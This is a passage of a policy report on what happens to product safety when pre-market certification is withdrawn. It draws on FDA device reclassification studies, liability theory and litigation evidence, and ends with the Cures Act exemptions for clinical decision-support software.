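# What happens to safety practice when pre-market certification is withdrawn

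## What certification before sale does, and the ways it is loosened

Pre-market certification is a required finding by a regulator or an approved body, before a product goes on sale, that the product meets set requirements. It includes approvals and clearances. Governments require it for medical devices, aircraft, buildings and many other things, and they sometimes drop or loosen the requirement. On 28 October 2026 the United States published a rule that ends the requirement for makers of certified health record software to disclose how they built and tested its predictive tools, such as alerts for sepsis. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's audit office.

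The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for that software, describes the programme as voluntary in its rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). But hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so a vendor without a certificate has few hospitals to sell to.

### The jobs of a certificate

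Certification before sale keeps bad products off the market, but most of its effect may come from the evidence that makers must produce for the review. For the riskiest medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for controlled studies, or at least well-documented clinical experience, and also inspects the factory. Without a review, a firm would pay for such studies only if it expected to earn the money back through sales or avoided lawsuits.

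A certificate also gives information to buyers who cannot test the product themselves. Economists have long disputed how much this is worth. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) contrasts two positions. Peltzman argued in 1973 that strict review raises the cost of entering a market and discourages innovation, while Carpenter and colleagues argued in 2010 that review builds demand for new products and so encourages firms to enter. The same rule can have both effects, since a small firm may be unable to afford the review and also unable to win a hospital's trust without it.

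Certification also leaves a dated record of what the maker claimed and tested, and an investigator or a court can hold the maker to it years later. Much of the argument over the October 2026 rule was about this use. ONC judged the disclosures by their value at the bedside, and its reasons for dropping them included that clinicians rarely opened them during care. Critics defended them as a record. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule from Nonalgorithmic, a site about health care and AI, concedes ONC's point but argues that the clinician on a night shift was never the main reader. It says the disclosures served the hospital committee that decides whether to switch a tool on, and that may later want to compare its performance with the vendor's promises.

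Finally, certification can protect the maker from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a high-risk device blocks many lawsuits under state law. Lawyers call this kind of protection a compliance defence, because the maker's compliance with the regulator's requirements limits what an injured patient can claim. Rogers notes that many moderate-risk devices also had substantial protection in the 1990s, while low-risk devices, which the FDA does not approve, had none. The protection is valuable, since product liability costs device makers up to 3.8% of their revenue by one estimate that Rogers cites.

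Loosening a requirement can affect these jobs differently. Ending a review takes away the regulator's power to refuse a product, which tends to reduce safety, but it may also end the maker's protection from lawsuits, which gives the maker a reason to be more careful. The net effect on safety depends on the product and on how the government loosens the requirement.

### How the United States classifies medical devices

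Medical devices show this most clearly, because the American system has several levels of review and the FDA regularly moves products between them. The agency oversees more than 190,000 distinct devices, which it groups into about 1,700 generic types. Under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, it assigns types to one of three classes by risk. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), a guide for Congress, describes what each class involves.

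Class I covers low-risk products such as elastic bandages. Their makers must follow what the FDA calls general controls: register their factories, list their products, label them properly, follow good manufacturing practice and report serious harm. Class II, for moderate risk, adds special controls suited to the device type, such as a performance standard or a patient registry. Class III covers devices that sustain life, sit inside the body or could otherwise cause serious harm, such as mechanical heart valves. FDA's *How is My Medical Device Classified?*, a training module for manufacturers, puts roughly 35% of devices in Class I, 53% in Class II and 9% in Class III. The other 3% are types that were on sale before the 1976 law and that the agency has never classified.

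Similar devices can be in different classes. An ordinary stethoscope is in Class I and exempt from review before sale. An electronic stethoscope falls under the same regulation but is in Class II, and its maker needs the FDA's clearance before selling it.

That clearance is called 510(k), after a section of the federal food and drug law. Most Class II devices need it and most Class I devices do not. The maker must notify the FDA at least 90 days before marketing the device and show its "substantial equivalence" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the differences must raise no new kind of question about safety and effectiveness, and the maker must submit performance data showing that the devices are comparable.

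A 510(k) clearance means only that the FDA found a device about as safe and effective as an older one, which may itself have reached the market by comparison with something older still. The chain can run back to a device on sale before 28 May 1976, when the amendments became law. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, concluded that the pathway does not thoroughly evaluate safety and effectiveness. The FDA still cleared 3,173 devices this way in 2017, 82% of all those it cleared or approved that year.

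Under premarket approval, the route for Class III devices, the FDA directly assesses whether scientific evidence gives reasonable assurance that the particular device is safe and effective for its intended use. The review nominally takes 180 days but often takes longer, and the FDA generally refers the first device of a kind to a panel of outside experts. Rogers cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly early-stage firms in which the average cost of bringing a device through the FDA was $24 million by the 510(k) route and $75 million by premarket approval. These are the firms' own estimates, so they are a better guide to the difference between the routes than to the cost of either one.

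Class III also contains some devices that nobody considers dangerous. As FDA's *Overview of Medical Device Classification and Reclassification* explains, any type of device that was not on the market before the 1976 law starts in Class III automatically, whatever its risk. Since 1997, makers of novel low- and moderate-risk devices have been able to request a lower class at the outset through the De Novo procedure. The FDA can reclassify older types on the basis of new information, after it publishes a proposal with its evidence, holds a panel meeting and considers public comments. A move to a lower class may therefore relax a considered judgement about risk, or it may only correct a class that was assigned automatically.

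### Forms of withdrawal

Moving a device to a lower class is one of several ways to end or loosen certification. These ways differ in who makes the change and how much of the old system remains.

- A statutory exemption takes a product out of the regulator's reach by law. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain clinical support and administrative software from the legal definition of a medical device, as Sarata notes.
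- Down-classification moves a type of device to a lower risk class with lighter requirements. The FDA moved soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II in 1994, nearly a decade after the process began.
- Enforcement discretion is a regulator's announced choice not to enforce a requirement that stays on the books. ONC had issued notices of this kind before 2026, and HHS, the health department to which it belongs, then proposed to make them permanent.
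- Self-declaration puts the maker's own statement in place of an outside finding. American makers of light-sport aircraft declare for themselves that a design meets an industry standard.
- Deletion of criteria keeps the certificate and shortens the list of things it certifies. The October 2026 rule cuts 14 of the 60 criteria for health record software and revises seven more, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.
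- An emergency waiver lifts a requirement during a crisis. In early 2020 the FDA let firms sell COVID-19 antibody tests that it had not yet reviewed.

The boundaries are not strict. For example, the FDA can drop the 510(k) requirement for a device without moving it to another class. RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, reported in *FDA to exempt five more unclassified devices from premarket notification* that the agency had announced that it intended to do this for five unclassified devices.

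The requirements that remain after certification is loosened matter more than the legal label. A device that moves from Class II to Class I usually no longer needs review before sale, but its maker must still register, label the product and report serious injuries, and the FDA can still order a recall. None of this applies to software that Congress has defined as something other than a device, including the duty to report injuries. Deleting criteria is less noticeable, because the buyer sees the same certificate as before and may not know that it now covers less. Under enforcement discretion, the written requirement stays in place, and the regulator can start enforcing it again without making a new rule.

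Governments have reasons besides industry pressure to loosen these requirements. Sarata describes Congress as pulled between the fear that unsafe devices will reach patients and the fear that costly rules will keep useful ones from them. Since 1997 the law has required the FDA to ask for the "least burdensome" evidence that will answer the regulatory question. If another check can do the same job for less money, withdrawing certification reduces safety only a little and may improve access considerably.

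### Substitute checks

Whenever certification is withdrawn, three possible substitutes come up: liability, voluntary practice, and the demands of buyers, payers and insurers. Each can do part of what certification did.

Liability lets people injured by a product sue its maker. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a firm more careful before any harm occurs, and more so once it has lost a compliance defence. The threat depends on the firm having something to lose, and a small company that could not pay the damages in a serious case can go bankrupt instead. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. In Rogers's model of device makers, losing the defence leads well-capitalised firms to spend more on safety than firms with few assets. Liability also gives buyers no information at the time of purchase.

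Voluntary practice is testing, standard-setting or disclosure that a maker or user undertakes without a legal duty. It often draws on the same technical material as regulation. National and international bodies write consensus standards for devices, and the FDA accepts many of these as part of a 510(k) submission. A firm could keep meeting such a standard after the submission was no longer required. It could also stop, or test and publish only the flattering results, and an outsider would have trouble telling which of these the firm was doing.

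Buyers, payers and insurers can refuse a product that lacks evidence. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to do this with predictive software by making the 31 items that vendors used to disclose a condition of the purchase contract, and by asking for them again at every update. This improves on voluntary practice because someone other than the maker does the checking. But each hospital has to pay for the expertise separately, and a small one may lack the staff to read the answers or the bargaining power to get them. The answers also stay in private files, where other hospitals cannot see them.

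How far any of these has replaced a certificate can be judged by whether checking continued, who did it, whether buyers could see the results, and whether harm changed. A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. A maker may test as thoroughly as before but show nobody the results, which leaves buyers without the information a certificate gave them. Harm may also hold steady after all checking has stopped, in which case no substitute can explain the result. Perhaps the certificate had been catching little, or perhaps the damage has yet to appear.

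### Why harm is hard to measure

The question about harm is the most important of the four and the hardest to answer. For American medical devices, the main source is the MAUDE database, which collects reports of deaths, injuries and malfunctions. Manufacturers must report. Hospitals must report deaths that involve a device but not malfunctions, and doctors and patients report voluntarily. Sarata repeats the FDA's warning against using these data to estimate how often a device causes harm or to compare rates between devices. A rise in reports may mean more injuries or more diligent reporting. If withdrawing certification also ends the duty to report, the count can fall to zero while injuries continue.

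Changes in use cause a second difficulty. Loosening a requirement is usually meant to bring in more firms and products, and if it does, more people use them. Suppose a device causes 100 serious injuries a year in a million uses, and after deregulation it causes 120 in a million and a half. Injuries have risen by a fifth, but the risk per use has fallen by a fifth, from 100 per million to 80. The count alone would wrongly suggest that the device had become more dangerous. Calculating the risk per use requires a separate record of how often people use the device. Rogers could do this with insurance claims for only a subset of device types, and reports that the safety findings held up there.

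Regulators tend, sensibly, to start by deregulating the products that worry them least. When the FDA moved a large group of device types from Class II to Class I in the 1990s, it chose them using a cutoff based on their past adverse events, which it did not disclose at the time. Comparing those devices with the ones still under review would make deregulation look safer than it is, because the deregulated group was safer to begin with. Comparing the same devices before and after the change could instead make deregulation look more dangerous than it is, because some types will have passed the cutoff thanks to a few lucky years, and their injury counts would rise again even if the rules had not changed.

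To deal with the selection problem, Rogers compares the newly deregulated device types with other Class I types that had similar scores under the FDA's rule, and checks that the two groups followed similar trends before the change. Serious harm did not rise in that comparison. The method is careful, but the result applies only to the products the FDA chose, which were established and mostly simple, like ventilator tubing. It does not show what would have happened if the agency had also released from review the devices on the other side of the cutoff, which it judged too risky.

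## Liability in place of review: medical devices moved to a lighter class

Moving a device to a lower class can make its manufacturer easier to sue, and the threat of lawsuits could partly replace the review that the FDA has dropped. How much it does so depends on how likely injured patients are to win in court and how much money the firm has to lose.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is enough

The economist Steven Shavell worked out the theory in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984) and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A simple version fits in one line. Suppose a firm can buy a precaution, such as an alarm or a stronger part, at a cost of c. If lawsuits are its only concern, it will do so when

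c < q × (p₀ − p₁) × min(H, A)

where p₀ is the probability of an accident without the precaution, p₁ the probability with it, H the harm an accident would do, A the firm's assets, and q the chance that the firm has to pay after an accident. The term min(H, A) means the smaller of H and A, since a firm cannot pay out more than it owns.

If a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the probability of a $500 million accident from 3% to 1%, it prevents $10 million of expected harm, five times its cost. A firm with $1 billion in assets and a 50% chance of having to pay for an accident would take the precaution, because it would save $5 million in expected damages (0.5 × 2% × $500 million). A firm with $100 million in assets and the same legal risk would not, because it would go bankrupt after paying the first $100 million and so would save only $1 million. The precaution saves a firm more than it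 costs only if the firm has more than $200 million in assets.

A compliance defence can have the same effect on a rich firm. If the defence cuts the chance of paying from 50% to 10%, the billion-dollar firm saves only $1 million by taking the precaution, so it too goes without. The harm to patients is the same in every case, and the precaution is still worth $10 million.

A regulator can require a precaution of every firm only if it knows about that precaution, and regulators know less than firms do about particular risks. Liability, however, fails when victims do not sue or firms cannot pay. Shavell weighed these weaknesses in a 1984 paper and concluded that neither regulation nor liability is always better and that society usually does best by using both.

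Rogers applies this reasoning to device makers. Under review, a maker must meet the FDA's required level of safety and gains nothing by exceeding it, because the compliance defence already protects it from lawsuits. Once review ends, the maker chooses its own level. Safety improves if the FDA required less than the fear of lawsuits would produce and worsens if it required more, so ending a weak review is more likely to help than ending a strict one.

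Rogers's model assumes that only expert regulators can see how much effort a firm puts into safety, so a safer device earns no extra sales. That is a reasonable simplification for ventilator tubing, but it leaves liability as the only thing in the model that could replace review.

### Which makers patients can sue

The 1976 device law bars states from setting device safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Lawyers call this displacement of state law pre-emption. Pre-emption matters to injured patients because they sue under state law, and a court that makes a firm pay for a dangerous design in effect requires a different one. Johnson's law review article *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation?* (2026) describes how the Supreme Court decided which devices the clause protects.

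Rogers told a Federal Trade Commission conference that until 1996 nearly every court that considered the question protected the makers of both Class II and Class III devices from lawsuits. That year the Supreme Court decided *Medtronic v. Lohr*, a case about a patient who needed emergency surgery after a pacemaker failed. The pacemaker was in Class III but had reached the market through 510(k) clearance, and Medtronic argued that the clearance protected it from the lawsuit. The Court let the patient's claims go ahead because it held that a finding that a device is equivalent to an older one sets no safety requirement that a lawsuit could contradict.

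*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst during surgery. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval, and the Supreme Court held that this approval imposes safety requirements specific to the device. Federal law therefore blocked the patient's claims of negligence and of strict liability, which is liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness. Patients cannot easily avoid this result by claiming that a maker broke FDA rules, because federal law can also displace state claims that come too close to enforcing the federal statute.

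Some Class II makers still have a defence, because courts have sometimes treated the FDA's special controls for a type of device as federal requirements. In *Kelsey v. Alcon Laboratories* (2019), a Utah trial court threw out design claims over a contact-lens disinfectant for this reason. Rogers lists similar outcomes for condoms, tampons, latex gloves and angioplasty catheters.

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) studied 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020 and found that litigation over devices with premarket approval dropped after *Riegel*.

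The two kinds of down-classification affect makers' liability differently. When a device moves from Class II to Class I, it loses its review, and its maker loses whatever defence against liability claims came with that review. A device that moves from Class III to Class II gets a lighter review and usually a set of special controls, so Rogers treats its maker's defence as intact. If liability can replace review, safety should hold up better after a move to Class I than after a move to Class II, even though only the move to Class I ends review.

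### How Rogers measured the effect

Rogers collected every reclassification from 1980 to 2015 and analysed those the FDA initiated. Twelve device types moved from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses, spinal fusion implants and digital mammography machines. The moves from Class II to Class I came mainly in two rounds, in 1996 and 1998, and included hospital beds and ventilator tubing. Rogers excluded moves that manufacturers had petitioned for from the main analysis. Patent filings for those devices jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests that firms petitioned when they already had new products ready.

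The method is a difference-in-differences comparison. If reported hospitalisations for one type of device rise by one a year after it changes class, while those for comparable devices rise by three, the estimated effect is two fewer reported hospitalisations a year. This assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the change, and Rogers found no sign that they were diverging beforehand.

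Because the FDA moved different devices in different years, an ordinary regression can mistakenly use devices that have already changed class as the comparison for devices that change later. Rogers avoids this by building a separate dataset for each event, containing the reclassified type and its own comparison types, and then stacking the datasets to estimate one average effect. Each reclassified type has three comparison groups:

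- Matched devices are the two types that never changed class and had the most similar record in the five years before the event. Rogers prefers this comparison.
- Similar devices treat the same kind of condition at about the same risk. For daily-wear soft contact lenses, which moved to Class II, the comparison is extended-wear lenses, which stayed in Class III.
- Later-moved devices changed class only after the period under study. The FDA eventually judged them suitable for the same move, so they should resemble the devices that it moved earlier.

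The reports of harm come from the MAUDE database for 1992 to 2019. Rogers counted those that recorded a death, a hospitalisation or a life-threatening event.

### After a lighter review

Moving device types from Class III to Class II increased patent filings and device submissions by at least 140% relative to the comparison groups. For the typical type, the number of new devices rose from about one a year to about four. Firms that had never submitted a device before entered at seven times the old rate, though from a base of less than one firm per type per decade. The firms with the least experience of the FDA increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with 50% for the most experienced. The new patents also received two to three times as many citations, a common measure of a patent's importance.

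The safety record is less reassuring. The table gives the estimated change in reports per device type per year after each kind of move. Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Reports per type per year | Average before the move | Change against matched devices | Change against similar devices | Change against later-moved devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to II: hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97* | +3.07 | +2.86 |
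| Class III to II: deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | +1.08 | +0.33 |
| Class II to I: hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77* | −1.12* | −3.39 |
| Class II to I: deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 | −0.29 | −0.14 |

Source: Rogers, main estimates.

Rogers concludes that the move to Class II had no consistent effect on safety, and acknowledges a possible rise in hospitalisations. The evidence for a rise is stronger than that summary suggests. In all three comparisons, the estimated increase is about three hospitalisations per device type per year, from a starting point of one every four years. Only one of the three estimates is significant in the main analysis, but with just 12 reclassified types, even a large effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. When Rogers repeated the analysis with another standard estimator, the rise was significant against all three comparison groups.

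Earlier versions of the work were more direct. Rogers headed one conference slide "Down-Regulation May Decrease Product Safety", and acknowledged in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that some adverse event rates had risen. The cost-benefit calculation in the 2025 paper also includes 1.08 extra deaths a year for each device type moved to Class II, though the uncertainty range extends slightly below zero. Rogers values the deaths at $10.8 million and the additional innovation at $32 million, so the calculation still favors the move despite a probable loss of safety.

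More reports do not necessarily mean more danger per patient, since the new devices probably led to more use. Rogers could not test this because the study linked only three of the 12 device types to insurance claims that record how often doctors use each device.

### After the end of review

When devices moved from Class II to Class I, reported harm fell relative to the comparison groups. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations fell by 61–71% and describes a 40–70% fall in deaths as suggestive. Prices for medical procedures that use these devices fell by about 30%. Inventors also paid more attention to safety. The chance that at least one patent filed for a device type in a given year mentioned safety roughly doubled from about 5%. Examples include a newborn scanning table that checks for magnetic objects and a gas gauge with an excess-pressure alarm.

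The percentages compare the deregulated devices with what Rogers estimates would have happened under continued review, not with earlier years. Before deregulation, the average device type had 0.14 reported hospitalisations a year. The estimated reduction, 1.77 a year, is more than ten times that, which is possible only if reports would otherwise have risen steeply. Rogers's figures imply that they would have reached roughly 2.5 to 2.9 a year under continued review and actually reached 0.7 to 1.1. Reported hospitalisations therefore probably went up after the FDA stopped reviewing these devices, but by much less than they did for comparable ones.

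Part of the general rise came from a change in record-keeping, because manufacturers' reports entered MAUDE in 1996, just as the first round of deregulation took effect. Rogers acknowledges that this probably enlarged the early estimates. To check, Rogers separated the reports by who filed them. Serious reports from hospitals, doctors and patients, whose coverage did not change in the same way, also fell after deregulation. Manufacturers' reports alone showed the same pattern with more uncertainty.

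The size of the improvement has changed between versions of the research. The conference slides reported a 25% fall in severe adverse events, a broader measure than hospitalisations. Deaths are so rare that the estimates for them depend on a few device types. However, every version found an improvement, and an improvement of any size is surprising after a safety review ends.

The FDA's recall records provide a check independent of MAUDE. From about seven years after deregulation, the deregulated types had about 0.5 fewer recalls per year than their matched comparisons, a reduction of around 50%. Because the records start only in 2000, they cannot show whether the two groups had similar numbers of recalls before the change.

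### Whether lawsuits explain the improvement

If the fear of lawsuits made devices safer, firms with more to lose should have improved most. Rogers linked manufacturers to their financial records and divided them into thirds by assets. Among the largest firms, the chance of filing a safety-related patent rose by more than 150%. Smaller firms responded less, and their serious adverse events fell by less. The formula predicts this pattern, but the financial records cover only publicly traded companies. The comparison therefore leaves out private start-ups with a single product, which are the firms most likely to be judgment-proof.

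Rogers also reports that bankruptcies among device firms rose relative to lawsuits after deregulation, which would fit the idea that small firms use bankruptcy to escape damages. The evidence is rough because it comes from keyword searches of a legal and news archive. It compares yearly counts of bankruptcy cases and injury claims in the industry, without tracing any claim to a bankruptcy.

A better test comes from 2015, when the FDA moved more than 200 further device types out of Class II. Most of these had no special controls, so after *Lohr* their makers could already be sued. Deregulation cut their costs without changing their legal risk. Entry by new firms rose faster than it had in the 1990s, but Rogers found no significant change in deaths, hospitalisations, life-threatening events or recalls.

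The economist Alex Tabarrok offers a rival explanation in a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, *FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022). He accepts that liability plays a part but argues that innovation itself makes devices safer, since new technology tends to be better. In 2015, however, innovation rose without a gain in safety, which counts against the idea that innovation is enough by itself.

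The 2015 test may have ended too early to settle the matter. Rogers found that serious events fell slightly right after the deregulation of the 1990s and by a larger amount five to seven years later, as new designs spread. Recalls diverged only after about seven years. The adverse event data for the 2015 devices cover four years, and the recall data cover up to eight. If better designs take that long to reach patients, a gain from innovation would barely have begun to appear in these data.

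The timing of *Lohr* is another difficulty for the liability explanation. The Supreme Court weakened the defence for all Class II devices in 1996, so devices that the FDA released in 1998 had already lost much of their protection, which puts them in nearly the same position as the devices released in 2015. If lawsuits drive safety, devices that stayed in Class II should also have become safer from 1996, and a comparison with them should show little effect. Yet comparisons with later-moved devices, which were in Class II throughout, also show a fall in harm, though the estimates are less precise.

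*Lohr* may have left some protection in place, and deregulation may have removed the rest. Courts and lawyers may also have taken years to act on the ruling. Liability remains a plausible cause of at least part of the improvement, and the pattern by firm size is hard to explain without it. But *Lohr* and two rounds of deregulation came within three years of each other in the 1990s, and the data cannot cleanly separate their effects.

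### Selection and missing reports

For the 1996 round, the FDA set its cutoff using a score that combined past injuries with expected use and health benefit. The exact inputs were not public, so Rogers approximated the score by weighting each death at 0.38, each serious injury at 0.30 and each less serious injury at 0.12. For the 1998 round, the agency also required that a device type have no recent deaths on record and well-understood characteristics, and that changes to its design be easy for users to notice or unlikely to add risk. Rogers accepts that the estimates therefore apply only to the lower-risk devices within each class.

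ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) drew the broader lesson that FDA regulation can hinder the safety improvements it is supposed to encourage. The evidence supports this for Class II review of simple, established products, where the review was weak to begin with, but not for Class III.

Rogers has also tried to extend the result to riskier devices. In the Cato Institute brief, Rogers noted that the deregulated types with the worst scores had improved the most, and estimated that deregulating the remaining 2,500 or so Class II types could be worth up to $55 billion a year. But devices with unusually bad records tend to improve anyway, because some of those records reflect bad luck that does not repeat. In the 2025 paper, a type's score has no detectable relationship with the change in its share of serious reports.

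Incomplete reporting is a harder problem. Rogers mainly replies that the comparison cancels out any under-reporting that stays constant over time, and that manufacturers must still by law report serious events in every class, with criminal penalties for failing to. The 2015 result also helps, because reports did not fall that year. If firms reported less once the FDA stopped reviewing their devices, reports should have fallen then too.

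Some reports never reached MAUDE, the public database. Galasso and Luo describe the FDA's Alternative Summary Reporting programme, which let makers of certain devices file quarterly summaries in place of individual reports. Between 1999 and 2019 the programme took in 5.8 million reports on about 100 product categories, while MAUDE took in 8.2 million. The FDA did not publish the programme's reports until after Kaiser Health News exposed it in 2019. The devices were disproportionately implants and Class III products, so the missing reports matter most for the estimates on moves from Class III to Class II. Because MAUDE's counts would be too low for devices in the programme, a reclassified device would look worse than it was if a comparison device was in the programme, and better if it was in the programme itself.

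Rogers could adjust for use in only 15 of the deregulated device types. He matched them to procedures in private insurance claims from 1996 to 2013 and divided serious events by the number of procedures. Serious events per procedure fell slightly more than the raw counts did. Most of the 15 are laboratory tests, such as assays for total protein in blood, and the others include hospital beds and hot packs. The adjustment makes it less likely that falling use explains the improvement, but it provides little evidence about implanted devices.

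### How old a device should be

Reviewers learn most about a device while its ways of failing are still unknown. Once those are familiar, engineers can write standards that address them, and another review adds less. Rogers tried to estimate when this happens by comparing the effect of reclassification on each device type with the type's age, counted from its earliest clinical study, patent or FDA submission. Rogers measured safety by the share of all reports that involve serious harm, which is less sensitive than a raw count to changes in how many people use a device.

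Older devices did better after reclassification. Rogers estimates that after a move from Class III to Class II, safety worsens for device types younger than about 30 years and improves for older ones. For moves from Class II to Class I, the threshold is about 63 years. More than 80% of current Class III types are older than 30 years, and a quarter of Class II types are older than 63. Rogers regards these as a large pool of candidates for lighter regulation.

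The thresholds are much less precise than they sound. The 30-year figure comes from only 25 device types. The 63-year figure comes from 293 types, but the relationship with age is so weak that the share of serious reports would rise by only about one percentage point for a type 30 years younger than the threshold. When Rogers used the number of serious events instead of the share, the relationship for moves to Class I was no longer distinguishable from zero.

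Age is also a poor measure of how well engineers understand a product. Rogers dates lumbar fusion devices to 1953, citing an article on a surgical technique for ruptured discs. By that reckoning the device was 54 years old when the FDA announced its reclassification in 2007, but a modern implant may have little in common with the 1953 operation. A rule based on age would treat a new material or mechanism as mature because the procedure it serves is old. Time since the last major design change would be a better measure, though the data would be harder to collect.

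### What happens when patients do sue

Rogers infers the effect of liability from changes in legal exposure, while Galasso and Luo study lawsuits directly. They collected the large federal cases in which courts combine many patients' claims about the same device. Between 1995 and 2020, patients filed more than 215,000 such claims against 16 of the 45 firms. The claims concerned only 28 of the 2,089 product categories in which the firms operated.

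Reports about devices that firms introduced during and after litigation were less likely to involve death or injury than reports about earlier devices, and firms filed more patents related to safety. These findings support the view that lawsuits push makers towards safer designs, and they come from data on actual litigation, which Rogers lacks. But Galasso and Luo studied leading firms, which can usually pay damages, so their findings do not show how a small firm responds.

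The improvement also arrives slowly, because a lawsuit can delay the safer replacement it eventually encourages. Cases lasted about seven years on average, and in any given year of an active case the defendant was about 40% less likely to submit a new device in the affected category. Competitors in the same category also slowed their submissions, but by less. Submissions recovered around the second year after the case ended. Firms did not cut back in other categories or file fewer patents, so they seem to have kept inventing but held back the new devices. One reason may be that plaintiffs can use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective, and lawyers advise caution about changing a product during a case.

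Liability also depends on information that the regulator publishes. Galasso and Luo compared devices whose reports appeared in MAUDE with those whose reports went into the unpublished programme. Devices with more public reports were more likely to face litigation, while additional hidden reports made no difference. Lawyers search the public database for potential cases. In the formula, public reporting raises q. Class I devices are still subject to the duty to report, so the FDA's records helped to make the threat of lawsuits credible after the agency stopped reviewing the devices. Ending the duty to report along with the review would weaken liability just as safety came to depend on it.

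### Firms that cannot pay and firms that patients cannot sue

Rogers proposes requiring small firms, defined by an asset threshold, to carry liability insurance. Insurers would bear the losses, so they would have a reason to charge careless firms more and to impose conditions such as maintenance rules, incident reporting and participation in recalls. Rogers would let the FDA reclassify devices before they reach the age thresholds where credible cover is available, and would set those thresholds higher where it is not.

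In the earlier example, the firm with $100 million in assets skipped a $2 million precaution because it could never pay the full $500 million. Suppose it must insure the whole amount. If the insurer has a 50% chance of having to pay, its expected cost is $7.5 million without the precaution and $2.5 million with it. If the premium reflects the difference, spending $2 million lowers the premium by $5 million, so the firm takes the precaution, as the rich firm did.

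The insurer has to be able to tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it cannot, it charges the same premium either way, and the firm has even less reason to spend the money than it had without insurance, because it no longer risks its own assets. An insurer that inspects designs and sets conditions does much of what the FDA reviewer did and needs similar expertise. It can price the risk of an established device from decades of claims, but new kinds of devices, for which FDA review matters most, have no such history.

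If a small firm has no insurance, the cost of its failure can fall on others. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. Galasso and Luo, summarising their earlier study, report that large suppliers then withdrew from the market for permanent implants, and innovation fell across many kinds of implant unrelated to jaws. The suppliers had earned little from these sales compared with the damages they might now face.

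Compulsory insurance does not solve the problem of makers that keep a compliance defence. Johnson criticises the combination of light review and legal protection in the FDA's Breakthrough Devices Program. Congress wrote the program into law in 2016 to speed up the review of promising new technology. The FDA can accept more flexible clinical evidence for these devices and let firms collect some of it after sale. By August 2025 almost 1,200 products had the designation and at least 160 were on the market. Johnson expects that breakthrough devices with premarket approval will generally keep their protection under *Riegel*, although the 2016 law does not address the question.

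A firm in that position faces less scrutiny before sale and little threat of lawsuits afterwards. Johnson found at least one recall of a breakthrough device in the most serious category, with at least one injury. A single case does not establish that the programme is unsafe, and Johnson objects mainly on the principle that patients should not have to bear the risk of a lightly tested product without a way to recover their losses. Rogers's results for moves to Class II give this objection some empirical support, because there too the FDA relaxed its review while the makers largely kept their defence, and reports of serious harm appear to have risen. Johnson would loosen pre-emption for breakthrough devices and have the FDA supervise them more closely during review and after sale, and considers the closer supervision especially important if pre-emption stays unchanged.

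## Medical software exempted from review, and whether hospitals tested it themselves

In 2016 Congress removed certain medical software from the legal definition of a device, so it requires neither review before sale nor injury reporting afterwards. Some of this software advises doctors about individual patients, and the hospitals that use it are the main remaining check on it.

### What Congress excluded

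Section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act lists five kinds of software that are not devices:

- administrative software, such as billing systems and appointment schedules
- software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with treating disease
- electronic patient records that do not interpret what they hold
- software that stores, transfers or displays test results and other device data
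- some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals recommendations about patients

For much of this list the law confirmed what the FDA already did. FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software*, a summary from the Food and Drug Law Institute, notes that the agency had not been actively regulating administrative, lifestyle or record software. Decision support was the category that mattered, and Congress exempted it only if it meets four conditions:

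1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from a diagnostic test, or patterns from an instrument such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations about it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

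The last condition relies on the clinician, instead of a reviewer, to catch errors. A doctor who can see why the software recommends a drug should be able to spot a bad recommendation. This is plausible for a program that shows the relevant page of a treatment guideline, but less so for a statistical model that combines dozens of measurements into one number, even if the maker describes the method in plain language.

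The maker decides for itself whether its product meets the four conditions for exemption. Congress did allow the health secretary to bring software back under FDA control, after notice and public comment, if the secretary finds that it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### From the 2022 guidance to the 2026 revision

It is easy to tell whether a program analyses a scan, but much harder to tell whether it supports a doctor's judgement or replaces it. The FDA has changed its mind about where that line falls. In a 2019 draft, the agency planned not to enforce its rules on software that only informed the care of patients with non-serious conditions. *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, a commentary by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that the final version dropped this policy.

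That final version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), read the exemption narrowly. Software could offer a doctor a list of options, even a ranked one, but the FDA treated a single specific answer, including a risk score or a probability of disease, as directing the doctor. It also excluded software for urgent decisions. Its reason was automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which the FDA thought more likely when the software gives only one answer or the doctor has little time.

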